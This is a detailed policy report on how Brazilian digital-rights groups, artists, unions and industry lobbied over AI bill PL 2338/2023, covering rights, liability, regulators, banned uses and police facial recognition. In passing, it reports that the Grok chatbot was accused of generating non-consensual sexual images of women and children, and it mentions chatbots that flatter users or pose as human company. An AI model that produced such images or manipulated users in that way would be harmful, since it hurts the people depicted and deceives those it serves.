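# Brazilian civil society's campaign on the AI bill PL 2338/2023

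## The bill, the organisations and their means of influence

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") is Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The bill would set general rules for the companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems in Brazil. Digital-rights groups, consumer advocates and university researchers, often alongside artists and trade unions, have pressed Congress to pass such a law and to make it stricter. Technology companies and industry associations have asked for a less strict law, or for more time. The bill has not become law. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still discussing it, with 37 other bills attached, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*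 (2026), a 1 October report by the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias.

### How the bill works

The bill sorts AI systems by how people use them. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) puts the first duty on the supplier, meaning whoever develops a system for the market or for a service under their own name. Before release, the supplier must assess the system's risk level and keep a record of the assessment.

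The bill prohibits uses that it classes as excessive risk. A government may not, for instance, give citizens a general score for their social behaviour and use it to ration public services illegitimately or disproportionately. High-risk uses remain lawful but require safeguards and an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. The 2023 version listed fourteen high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. A regulator could reclassify a system that its supplier had rated too leniently, and could add new uses to the prohibited or high-risk list after a public consultation.

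The bill lists credit scoring as high-risk, so if a bank buys software to decide who gets a loan, duties fall on both the developer and the bank, which the bill calls the operator. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review.

### The path through Congress

An earlier bill, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, consisted mostly of principles. The Chamber approved it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), researchers at the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN), later criticised it for not requiring impact assessments. They also objected to its liability rule, which would have required an injured person to prove that a developer or operator was at fault. This is hard to prove for systems that even developers struggle to understand.

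In early 2022 Pacheco created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. According to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), the papers for a later committee hearing, the jurists held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers, received 103 written submissions and finished in December 2022 with a report of more than 900 pages. On 3 May 2023 Pacheco filed a bill based largely on their draft.

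That August the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the new bill together with PL 21/2020 and several related proposals. Senator Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur, the legislator who drafts a committee's report and its version of a bill. Gomes filed a first report in June 2024 and kept revising it until the committee approved it on 5 December. The Senado Federal's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists amendments numbered up to 244. On 10 December the full Senate adopted Gomes's substitute text, a complete redraft, with four senators recorded against. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee there took it up.

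### The organisations

The broadest body in the campaign is Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, "the Coalition"), a network of organisations that defend human rights in digital life. It grew out of the movement for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, and dates from July 2016. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) listed 53 members in an August letter to the Chamber, while Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) counted 43 the following July. The members work together without a hierarchy. They had run a similar campaign before, and by the Coalition's own account, its work between 2018 and 2020 was fundamental to the passage of Brazil's data protection law and the creation of the data protection authority, the ANPD.

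Two of the best-known participants, Data Privacy Brasil and Idec, belong to the Coalition. Data Privacy Brasil is a research association that works on data protection and digital rights. Idec is a consumer-protection institute that says it has been a member since the Coalition was founded. One person listed on Data Privacy Brasil's "About" page also sits on Idec's board of directors.

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute directed by Ronaldo Lemos, is on neither of the Coalition's membership lists and took part in the Senate debate in its own name. The position of one is therefore not evidence of the other's views.

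The Coalition's academic members include LAPCOM, a communications policy laboratory at the University of Brasília, and a group at the University of São Paulo that monitors political debate online. The research group EDHIA is not a member. Professors from several universities also spoke at hearings as individual experts.

Data Privacy Brasil was involved in drafting the text from the beginning through its director, Bruno Bioni. He was one of the 18 jurists on the commission, according to the organisation and the Senado Federal membership list. When the commission presented its work, its rapporteur, the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, thanked Bioni and four other group coordinators for producing chapters of the draft, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Neither Lemos nor Celina Bottino, who later spoke for ITS Rio at Senate hearings, was on the commission.

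This history helps to explain why the campaign defended the bill's framework while asking for changes within it. The Coalition published a letter of support for the bill on 14 June 2023, six weeks after Pacheco filed it. Its members broadly liked the framework, which one of their own had helped to write.

### How the campaign worked

As groundwork for the campaign, Azevedo and colleagues completed a technical note for the Coalition in August 2023. It covered the bill by subject, from its founding principles to civil liability, and showed their proposed wording beside the original, in a form that a senator's staff could copy straight into an amendment. In article 2, which lists the foundations of AI policy, they added the protection of children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. Some proposals were small, such as deleting a principle on the "traceability"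 of decisions from article 3 because readers might confuse it with the separate dispute over tracing people's communications. A year later the Coalition was citing article 2 of a revised version as a protection for vulnerable groups, but it is hard to tell how much credit the note deserves, because Senator Alessandro Vieira had meanwhile filed an amendment on children and adolescents.

The same specialists spoke at public hearings. Bioni addressed the CTIA on 17 October 2023, at a session on the jurists' report. Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN and Fernanda Rodrigues of the research institute IRIS followed on 26 October, and Paula Guedes spoke for the Coalition's AI working group on 2 July 2024. Guedes and Rodrigues were still the working group's contacts when the Coalition wrote to the Chamber in August 2025. A fairly small group of people seems to have handled the campaign's technical work in both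 houses.

Open letters tended to appear when a vote was approaching. The Coalition issued one, whose title called for a Brazilian AI law that protects rights, on 8 July 2024, the day before Gomes's report was on the CTIA's agenda. If the letter was meant to secure a vote, it failed. The committee postponed the item, and Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to delay both the debate and the vote.

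In October 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede put a leaflet online, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos* ("Artificial intelligence is already affecting everyone"), for legislators less inclined to read article-by-article comment. It matched groups of voters with reported harms. Students in Rio de Janeiro and Recife had used AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and police had detained a Black man at a football stadium after a facial recognition error. The leaflet then listed, article by article, what the July version of the bill would do about such problems. The Coalition demanded that Congress move the bill forward, but criticised it for still lacking the ban it wanted on facial recognition in policing.

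Once the bill reached the Chamber, the Coalition had to persuade a new set of legislators. By August 2025 it had run a training course on AI for deputies and their staff. On 7 August it sent the special committee two short briefing papers, one on rights and one on risk categories, and asked for meetings in Brasília between 18 and 21 August.

### Artists and unions

The campaign also benefited from people whom digital-rights groups do not usually represent. On 8 April 2024, creators' and media organisations wrote to the Senate asking for copyright provisions in the bill to stop what they saw as the taking of rights from artists, academics and journalists. The signatories included ECAD, which collects music royalties, the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil, the broadcasters' association ABERT and the newspaper association ANJ. A film workers' union, SINDCINE, sent its own request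 in May.

Artists then appeared in person at a CTIA hearing on 3 July 2024 on the governance of AI systems and impact assessment. Four of the eleven speakers represented creative workers: the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, the head of an association of children's authors and illustrators, and a co-founder of a movement of dubbing artists. Other speakers came from Google and the banking federation. Gomes read out a revised report the following day. The Coalition's leaflet summarised articles 60 to 65 of that version as a duty to obtain artists' consent and to pay them when developers use their work for AI training or data mining.

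Those articles cannot be credited to the singers alone, because newspapers, broadcasters and record companies had asked for copyright protection months earlier and have their own influence in Congress. The Coalition presented payment for artists as one of the bill's merits, although copyright was not an obvious cause for a group whose members include Creative Commons Brasil and Wikimedia Brasil, which both promote the free sharing of works. These documents show an alliance based on overlapping demands and shared timing, but they contain no joint programme.

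The link with organised labour looks similar. Carlos Coninck Júnior, a lawyer for the Central Única dos Trabalhadores (CUT), a national trade union confederation, spoke at the hearing on 2 July 2024 where Guedes represented the Coalition. The leaflet's promise to workers was that the bill would bring assessments of AI systems that affect jobs and rules to limit mass displacement.

### The organised opposition

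The business-led Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial set out the fullest early case against the bill in an open letter of 7 November 2023, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta o cenário internacional*. The signatories included the software companies' association ABES, the AI industry association Abria, the São Paulo commerce federation Fecomércio SP and the Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank. Demi Getschko, who heads the body that runs Brazil's .br internet domain, signed as a university professor.

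The signatories first objected to the bill's timing. The jurists had reported in December 2022, one month after Brazilians first gained access to a generative AI platform, so the draft reflected an earlier stage of the technology. It also drew heavily on the European Union's proposed AI law, which EU institutions were still negotiating. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia had chosen principles and voluntary agreements while they waited for clearer international direction, and the signatories thought Brazil should be as cautious.

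They also objected to the bill's fixed risk categories and central agency, and wanted each sector's regulator to apply common principles instead. For example, they argued that no one was better placed to govern AI in aircraft than the civil aviation regulator, ANAC, which had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023. They feared that the bill's liability rules and penalties would be among the strictest in the world and drive research abroad, leaving Brazil a consumer of other countries' technology. The letter ended with eight requests, including an extension of the CTIA's term, a formal regulatory impact analysis and renewed consideration of PL 21/2020.

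The point about generative AI was fair, and the bill's supporters had partly conceded it. Azevedo and colleagues gave the subject its own chapter in their August note, but they drew the opposite lesson, that the speed of the technology was a reason to regulate. The charge of haste is weaker. The jurists had spent most of 2022 on their draft, the CTIA had heard 83 speakers by the start of November 2023, and the Senate did not vote until thirteen months after the letter, by which time the EU had adopted its law. PL 21/2020, which the signatories wanted senators to reconsider, had itself gone through the Chamber under an urgency procedure, and the LAPIN researchers complained that the process lacked broad public participation.

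The evidence on innovation was thin. The signatories cited an estimate that generative AI could raise Brazilian productivity by about 1.5 percentage points over ten years, but they gave no figure for how much the bill would reduce that gain. The impact analysis they requested might have provided one. Their concern extended beyond business. Gomes's report noted that the federal audit court, the TCU, had warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation and favoured a flexible, iterative approach.

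The Confederação Nacional da Indústria (CNI), the national industry confederation, did not sign the November letter but became a prominent opponent the following year. Its technology director spoke on 1 July 2024 at the hearing on risk categories, which are the core of the bill. The seven speakers that day included representatives of ABES and Abria but nobody from the Coalition. A CNI lawyer spoke on 4 September at a session on self-regulation, as did Lemos of ITS Rio.

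This account of what CNI did outside the hearing room relies mainly on its critics. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, members of DiraCom, a Coalition organisation, wrote in Brasil de Fato in November 2024 that CNI had joined technology companies in arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and the businesses that rely on AI. By their account, CNI also wanted the worker protections removed, and the version that Gomes read to the committee on 28 November had lost most of them.

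## Rights for affected people and the body that would enforce them

Pacheco's 2023 bill gave its main rights to anyone affected by an AI system, regardless of the system's risk level. The Senate's version entitles people to notice, data protection and freedom from unlawful discrimination in their dealings with any system, but they can demand an explanation, contest a decision or obtain human review only when the system is high-risk.

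The groups disagreed about this split. Idec (2024), commenting on a draft that Gomes had presented that April, wanted one set of rights for all systems, because a threshold would leave people arguing over which side of it they fell. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's briefing paper on rights, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, which the Chamber committee received in August 2025, called the list of rights non-negotiable but accepted that rights should vary with risk. The Coalition's amendments would soften the split but keep it.

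| Right | 2023 bill | Senate text | Coalition's 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Art. 5(I): all systems | Art. 5(I): all systems except those solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence | Art. 5(I)–(II): adds the system's capabilities and limitations |
| Explanation | Art. 5(II): all systems | Art. 6(I): high-risk only | Art. 6: high-risk, or any system shown to cause danger or harm |
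| Contestation | Art. 5(III): decisions with legal effects or a significant impact | Art. 6(II): high-risk only | Art. 6: high-risk, or any system shown to cause danger or harm |
| Human review | Art. 5(IV): human participation, all systems | Art. 6(III): high-risk only | Art. 5(VI): all systems |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Arts. 5(V) and 12: all systems | Art. 5(III): all systems | No change |

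### What each right involves

Before a person contracted or used a system, article 7 of the 2023 bill required that they receive clear information about its purpose, its operator, the part humans played in decisions and the kinds of personal data involved. Azevedo and colleagues pointed out that this wording left out people assessed or monitored by a system they had not contracted or used, such as a bank customer whose credit profile is assessed by a computer or a passer-by in front of a facial recognition camera. They proposed extending the duty to every interaction with a system and every use of a person's data. They also warned about companies giving people more information than anyone could read. The Senate's chapter on rights has no equivalent list of required information. It requires only that people be told, with standard icons, that they are interacting with a system.

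For high-risk systems, the Senate text requires a free explanation in simple language within a reasonable time. Companies may protect trade secrets, and the regulator may set simpler procedures for small firms. Idec accepted secrecy for a system's code but not for the basic criteria behind its decisions. Another clause makes all the high-risk rights depend on the state of the art in technology. The Coalition wanted to delete it, arguing that nobody should deploy a system that its own developers and users cannot explain even minimally. But its own draft keeps the same qualification in the item on human review. Azevedo and colleagues had argued in 2023 that even when nobody can trace how a system reached a particular result, tests of its training data and outputs can show whether it discriminates.

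Gomes's April 2024 draft replaced human review with a right to human supervision and dropped the right to request a review. In *PL 2338* (2024), staff of the data protection authority (ANPD) asked senators to restore both. They regarded supervision more as a duty of the company running the system than as a right that an affected person could exercise. Articles 6 and 8 of the Senate text follow this proposal closely, although the ANPD had taken much of the wording from the 2023 bill.

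The exemption in Article 8 also grew between drafts. Under the April 2024 draft, a company could avoid human intervention or review only by showing that it was impossible. The Senate text waives human supervision if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the company adopts effective alternatives. The Coalition would keep systems that qualify for this exemption off the market. That is a severe rule for systems that people could supervise with great effort, but the exemption gives companies less reason to build systems that people can supervise.

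Every version of the bill protects people against discrimination by any AI system, but the wording has become less detailed. Article 12 of the 2023 bill banned systems that could cause direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination, even through apparently neutral criteria. Gomes's April draft removed the article. Idec asked for it to be restored, but the Senate text has only a brief statement of the right in article 5. Idec gave the postcode as an example of an apparently neutral criterion. It said that when the credit bureau Serasa Experian used the first three digits in scoring, the result had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived.

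The groups also asked for rights that appeared on neither list. The Coalition wanted companies to tell people clearly when their information is used to train AI, and to let them refuse. Data Privacy Brasil proposed a similar right to object in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), citing X, LinkedIn and Meta, which had begun using customers' data for training by default. It also proposed a right against abusive manipulation, aimed at chatbots that flatter their users or imitate human company. This right would require developers to limit how human their products seem.

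### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's automated system refuses a woman a loan. The 2023 bill, which lists credit scoring as high-risk in article 17, lets her ask the bank for an explanation, contest the refusal and ask for human involvement. If the bank does not resolve her complaint in time, she can petition the regulator under article 32. She is least protected before the decision, because the duty to inform her in advance may not cover a system that only the bank uses.

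The Senate text gives a person refused credit by a bank's AI system no right to know the reasons, contest the refusal or have a person review it. CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society representatives that steers internet policy in Brazil, pointed out in a 2026 technical note that credit scoring is missing from the high-risk list in article 14. The bank must still tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, respect their data protection rights and avoid unlawful discrimination. Article 11 also lets them complain to the competent authority or go to court.

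She might argue that a loan is an essential private service, which article 14 does cover, or wait for a regulator to classify credit scoring as high-risk. Brazil's data protection law separately guarantees review of automated decisions, as Idec noted. Her main difficulty is evidence, because without the bank's reasons she may never find out that it discriminated against her. Credit bureaus' categories give some cause for suspicion. According to CGI.br, Serasa's Mosaic model sorted Brazilians into groups ranging from "rich, sophisticated and influential" to "ageing on the periphery".

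The Coalition's amendments on rights would let her obtain human review whatever the system's risk level, but she could demand an explanation only after someone had shown danger or actual harm. The draft does not specify who must show it, so she might have to prove harm before getting the information she needs to prove it. Idec and CGI.br would help her more directly by listing credit scoring as high-risk, though CGI.br would do so only where AI plays a decisive part in the assessment.

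A separate consumer bill on AI, which a Chamber committee approved in June 2026, contains some of the same rights.

### Who pays for harm

A loan applicant may also want compensation if a refusal costs her money. Article 27 of the 2023 bill made suppliers and operators strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems, so a victim would not have to prove fault. For other systems, it presumed fault unless the company could prove that it had taken proper care. The April 2024 draft kept these rules as article 32 but no longer listed credit scoring as high-risk, so the applicant would have had only the weaker protection of presumed fault.

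Azevedo and colleagues thought the rule was better than the one in PL 21/2020 but doubted that Brazil needed it. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities. The new rule, which resembled a position of the European Parliament, would make strict liability the exception for AI. They also objected that each company would be liable only for its own share of the harm. The applicant would have to work out how much of her loss came from the bank and how much from its software supplier, which is difficult when several companies have contributed to a system.

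Idec asked for strict and joint liability for every AI system, so that a victim could claim the whole sum from any company responsible. It argued that consumers already had this protection under the consumer code, and that the constitution made public bodies strictly liable too. Idec thought reversing the burden of proof was not enough, because an opaque system can make the defect hard to find. It also feared that companies would monitor their products less carefully if they could escape liability by disproving fault. These are reasonable arguments from principle, but Idec cited no Brazilian case in which a victim of an AI error had lost for lack of proof. The business-led coalition already considered the bill's rules too strict.

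### The impact assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment is meant to catch problems before they reach people like the loan applicant. Article 25 of the Senate text requires the developer or deployer (the company or public body that puts the system to use) to carry one out whenever a system or its use is high-risk. The Senate made a preliminary assessment of the risk level optional. The full assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. The developer shares it with the regulator for its sector.

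The company must begin the work before release, continue it throughout the system's life, and update it at least whenever the system changes significantly. If an unexpected and serious risk appears later, the company must immediately alert the regulator, the other companies in the supply chain and, where necessary, the people affected. The bank in the example would not automatically have to do any of this, because credit scoring is not on the list.

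Regulators would decide when the public may take part in the assessment. Data Privacy Brasil wanted participation to be compulsory unless the ANPD, working with sector regulators, allowed a simplified procedure or none. Under its proposal, civil society organisations could represent affected people, and whoever carried out the assessment would have to invite vulnerable groups. The organisation also drafted a minimum method with four stages: preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring. The record would include the number of people the system might affect, its logic, its test results and any remaining risk. Sector regulators could require outside professionals to carry out the assessment in certain cases.

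Article 46 has the ANPD set rules on what companies must disclose about their use of AI, within the limits of trade secrecy. Data Privacy Brasil wanted companies to tell the public about remaining risks. Azevedo and colleagues had asked for more. They wanted each public body to publish the supplier, price and potential risks of every AI system it used, instructions for contesting the system's decisions and, for high-risk systems, the impact assessment. They also wanted all developers and operators to disclose their systems' environmental effects, including energy and water use. The researchers cited a Google data centre in Uruguay that could consume 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use.

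Industry groups had complained that the bill's obligations would burden innovation. Data Privacy Brasil replied that a fixed method would make compliance easier, since companies would not have to wait for each regulator's rules or risk a penalty for choosing the wrong method in good faith. CGI.br similarly argued that the preliminary assessment could be a simple comparison of the system with the legal categories. Both arguments are plausible, but they do less to justify compulsory consultation, which takes time and money even when the rules are clear. Data Privacy Brasil did not estimate the cost of consultation.

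As a compromise on secrecy, Azevedo and colleagues proposed letting the regulator audit a system regardless of industrial secrets but requiring it to protect what it learned. Part of their draft seems to have survived in the Senate text, where some of the wording is almost identical. Both let the regulator order audits and accredit research institutions for access to data under criteria open to public consultation, and both call for rules on reporting serious incidents. The Senate text omits their phrase about auditing regardless of industrial secrets and requires confidential treatment to protect those secrets.

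### The ANPD and the sector regulators

The Senate text authorises the government to create a national system of AI regulation and governance, the SIA. The ANPD would coordinate it and issue general rules. Sector regulators would make specific rules, supervise companies and impose sanctions in their own fields. A council called Cria would handle cooperation between regulators, and a committee of experts and scientists, Cecia, would give technical guidance. The ANPD would have full powers, including sanctions, over economic activities that have no regulator. The Central Bank, which the ANPD named as an example of a sector regulator, would probably handle the refused loan.

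Sector regulators' decisions would prevail on technical matters within regulated markets, and these regulators would specify which systems count as high-risk. This partly matches the sector-based model that Getschko and the business groups supported in their letter of November 2023. CGI.br also welcomed a decentralised design with the ANPD as coordinator.

Data Privacy Brasil expected the design to produce conflicting rules. Under its amendments, sector regulators could issue their own rules only after the ANPD had set general ones. The ANPD could revise the regulators' high-risk classifications and would have priority in opening investigations. This would make the law more consistent, but it would also give the ANPD final authority in fields such as health and telecommunications, where Data Privacy Brasil acknowledged that other agencies have the expertise.

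Article 41 also lets companies regulate themselves to some extent by forming non-profit associations. Lemos appeared at the Senate's session on self-regulation, but this does not show which model ITS Rio preferred. The LAPIN researchers were wary of voluntary schemes. The 2023 bill let the regulator treat adherence to a code of good practice as a sign of good faith when setting sanctions, and the researchers wanted companies to prove first that they had tried to implement the code.

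A strong coordinator is of limited use if the government can pressure it. The 2023 bill had left the government to choose the regulator. Azevedo and colleagues asked for a body with its own budget, secure terms for its directors and the final administrative say over its decisions. They accepted the ANPD for the role, provided it gained the necessary powers, money and staff. In May 2024 the ANPD asked for similar guarantees and proposed itself as coordinator. It had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it also made a sound argument that the regulator would have to supervise other public bodies, which is hard to do while subordinate to one of them.

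The groups also wanted a formal voice for civil society. The Senate text creates Cecia but leaves its composition to later regulation. Data Privacy Brasil proposed an amendment that would guarantee a balanced membership of government, researchers, companies and civil society, with attention to regional, gender and racial diversity, and a secretariat funded by the ANPD. The ANPD would also have to hold public consultations and hearings before issuing rules. However, the amendment would weaken the committee's mandate from guiding and supervising AI development to advising on it.

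Naming the ANPD in the bill created a constitutional difficulty. Brazil's constitution reserves certain bills about the organisation of the executive branch for the president, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. Idec acknowledged in 2024 that Congress had limited power to designate the regulator, but still urged senators to settle the question. The executive introduced PL 6.237/2025 to fix the possible defect. If Congress passed PL 2338/2023 without it, a company facing an ANPD penalty could ask a court to rule that the agency had never validly received the power to impose it. According to CGI.br, the new bill gives the ANPD the same role in issuing general guidance as the Senate text does, and makes it the regulator for activities that have none. The new bill refers to "economic and social" activities, while the Senate text mentions only economic ones, so the ANPD's powers could reach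 some non-commercial uses of AI. CGI.br also offered to join CRIA, which in the new bill is a committee on AI regulation and innovation.

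## Banned uses and the list of high-risk systems

People refused a loan lost their right to an explanation when credit scoring came off the high-risk list. The 2023 bill and the Senate text also differ on which uses they ban and whether companies must check their systems against the lists.

### How a system gets its category

Article 12 of the Senate text makes the preliminary risk assessment optional, and a company that does one can count it in its favour if it later faces a penalty. Under the 2023 bill, a supplier risked a penalty for a false or incomplete assessment. Gomes wrote in *Complementação de Voto*, his last report to the CTIA, that he had relaxed the rules out of respect for economic freedom.

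CGI.br called this contradictory, since the bill makes companies responsible for managing risk but doesn't require them to assess it. A company that skips the assessment might not realise that its product is illegal. In the European Union, by comparison, a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its reasons before releasing it.

In its August 2025 paper on risk classification, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory. It argued that this could not hold back innovation, because article 1 already exempts research and testing before release. The exemption answers only part of the objection, since a company would still have to pay for the assessment at launch. The Coalition would let small firms do a simpler assessment but give them the same duties as anyone else if they sold a high-risk system. Without those duties, it feared,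 large groups could leave risky development to small firms and buy them afterwards.

Under the 2023 bill, a use had to meet at least one of nine criteria, such as scale of use, irreversible harm and opacity, to be added later to either list. Articles 15 and 16 of the Senate text let regulators add high-risk uses under set criteria, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. It is less clear who could add a prohibition. In the Coalition's reading, uses can be added to the banned list but not removed from it, but the updating procedure the Coalition describes is for high-risk systems.

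During the Senate debate, a commentary in Brasil de Fato described a move to stop regulators from designating new high-risk systems. Gomes let regulators keep this power, arguing that a closed list would soon be out of date and would unfairly favor companies whose risky uses were not on it. He accepted part of an amendment that obliges regulators to justify each addition.

### The prohibited uses

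Article 13 of the Senate text bans the development, implementation and use of AI systems:

- meant to induce behaviour that harms people's health, safety or other fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end;
- meant to judge, from personality, characteristics or past behaviour, how likely people are to commit crimes or reoffend;
- meant to enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
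- that public authorities use to give people a universal score for access to services, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
- that are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- that identify people remotely by their biometrics, in real time and in places open to the public, with four exceptions.

The 2023 bill banned only manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring, and treated crime prediction as high-risk. Gomes's April 2024 draft banned more uses. On 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other bodies sent him a joint submission asking for further bans. The others were #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), a campaign against facial recognition in policing; two criminal-justice organisations, Rede de Justiça Criminal and IBCCRIM; Complexos; and EDHIA, which belongs to the training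 school of the federal public defender's office.

The Senate gave the signatories some of what they wanted. The April draft banned only the implementation and use of these systems, and the signatories asked senators to ban development and distribution too. The Senate text covers development but not distribution. The draft had also banned autonomous weapons only if they lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated humanitarian law. The Senate removed those conditions, as the signatories had asked. However, the version Gomes gave the committee exempts systems made and used solely for national defence, so the ban would affect police forces more than the army.

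The first three items on the list depend on what a system is meant to do. The Coalition wants to delete the words "with the purpose of", because intent is hard to prove. It says the current wording would permit a tool that generates sexual images of children, provided that nobody built it for that purpose. CGI.br cited a case from January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was accused of producing non-consensual sexual images of women and children on a large scale. Nobody designed Grok to do this, so the ban would probably not cover it.

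CGI.br's remedy is narrower. Article 13 already obliges developers to take measures against prohibited uses, and CGI.br's amendment would let a regulator ban a system whose developer had repeatedly failed to do so. This seems better than the Coalition's proposal to ban outright any system that makes abusive images possible, which might catch every general image generator, including those with good safeguards. The Coalition's redraft also narrows the first ban in one respect, by limiting it to "subliminal techniques". CGI.br would add a ban on systems meant to produce sexual images of anyone without their consent. It cited a 2025 Safernet Brasil survey that found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states.

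The bill lists crime prediction as both a banned and a high-risk use. Article 13 bans systems meant to assess people's risk of offending, while article 14 classes as high-risk those that administrative authorities use to predict offences from personal profiles. An agency could therefore argue that its software is merely high-risk. The Coalition and CGI.br both want to remove prediction from article 14. The Coalition relied on research by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a system used in the United States. CGI.br objected in principle, arguing that better data cannot fix a method that treats people as suspects before any offence has occurred. It would still allow AI to help investigators weigh evidence, as a high-risk use.

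The Senate text classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. The Coalition wants to ban it in public and semi-open places, except for treatment in a clinic with informed consent and direct human supervision. It says that facial features don't reliably show feelings, which people express differently across cultures, and compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise criminals by their bodies. The joint submission cited a 2023 report on schools in Paraná that monitored pupils' emotions. But the Coalition would also delete the high-risk entry, so emotion recognition in private settings, such as a video interview, might be on neither list unless another entry covered it.

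CGI.br wants to delete the phrase "in an illegitimate or disproportionate way" from the ban on social scoring. It argues that a universal score for access to public services is always illegitimate because it makes constitutional rights conditional on behaviour. The phrase has been in the bill since 2023, and the Coalition does not argue against it in its August paper.

### Facial recognition in public places

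The groups' longest dispute with legislators is over cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a police database. All three versions of the bill restrict this technology but allow police to use it.

| | 2023 bill, art. 15 | April 2024 draft, art. 14 | Senate text, art. 13(IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Public security use allowed only in listed cases | General ban with exceptions | General ban with exceptions |
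| Separate federal law | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Court authorisation | Required in all cases | Required for criminal inquiries and proceedings | Required for criminal inquiries and proceedings |
| Criminal inquiries | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Reasonable evidence of involvement, no other means of proof, no minor offences | Same as April draft |
| Victims and missing people | Allowed | Allowed, also for grave and imminent threats to life or safety | Same as April draft |
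| Offenders caught in the act | Allowed | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Crimes with a prison sentence above two years, with immediate notice to a judge |
| Fugitives, arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions | Not listed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human check | An official reviews the match before anyone acts on it | An official reviews the match | An official reviews the match |

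The requirement for a separate law was the strongest safeguard in the 2023 bill, because police could not have relied on article 15 until Congress had passed that law. The change to the human check could also matter, because an officer who reviews a match after an arrest has not protected the person arrested.

The signatories argued in their joint submission that these exceptions would defeat the ban. A camera has to scan everyone who walks past to find one wanted person, and none of the exceptions prevents that. The signatories thought constant scanning would discourage people from exercising their rights, including the right to assemble, whether or not their faces were in a database. They expected the exception for offenders caught in the act to enlarge the databases considerably. They also complained that the April draft had dropped the few guarantees in Pacheco's bill.

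CGI.br later pointed out a practical difficulty: if a judge authorises facial recognition after a crime, the system helps only if it was already running when the crime happened. To catch someone in the act, police would have to know when to switch it on. CGI.br also warned that police could use such systems for other purposes. Buenos Aires set one up to find about 40,000 fugitives, and officials used it to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

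The argument is convincing for crimes in progress and for fugitives whose whereabouts are unknown. It is weaker for a missing child, since police could run the cameras at a bus station for only a few hours. They would still scan every traveller during that time, but many people would accept that.

Another defect, which both organisations noticed, is that the Senate text does not give the excepted uses a risk level. The 2023 bill listed biometric identification as high-risk, so the duties for high-risk systems would have applied to police cameras. Under the Senate text, police might have fewer duties when scanning a crowd than a welfare office has when using AI to decide who qualifies for benefits.

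In August 2025 the Coalition asked the Chamber to delete all four exceptions. The Coalition's wording would limit the ban to public security, while the Senate's ban has no such limit and could also cover shops and stadiums. The Senate text and the groups' redrafts apply only to real-time identification, so police could still search recorded footage later. The joint submission had criticised both real-time identification and later searches of footage.

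### The evidence on errors

The Brazilian evidence of wrongful arrests consists mainly of individual cases. Transparência Brasil describes several in *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a December statement issued with the Coalition and the #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira campaign. In April 2025, a camera at a São Paulo health clinic mistook an 80-year-old man for a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Rio de Janeiro, another error led police to take a public servant from a racial equality conference to a station. A woman in Sergipe was misidentified twice at the same event and urinated in fear when police seized her. The statement dates her case to 2024, but the Coalition's August paper cites a November 2023 news story about what appears to be the same incident. Sergipe stopped using its system after a football fan was wrongfully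 detained, according to the joint submission.

These cases show that the errors do serious harm. The groups do not say how many people the cameras scanned or how many alerts were correct, so the cases cannot establish how common the errors are. The statement's claim that the errors have "a preferred target: black people" has the same problem. As evidence of racial disparity, the Coalition and CGI.br cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender, not the systems that Brazilian police use to match faces to a database.

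The main recent Brazilian source on facial recognition is a 2025 national survey by the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a public security research centre. CGI.br cites its findings that the technology has a low rate of correct matches, is used with little transparency or supervision, and has led to the detention of innocent people. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reported the researchers' view that the Senate's exceptions are in practice "a broad authorisation".

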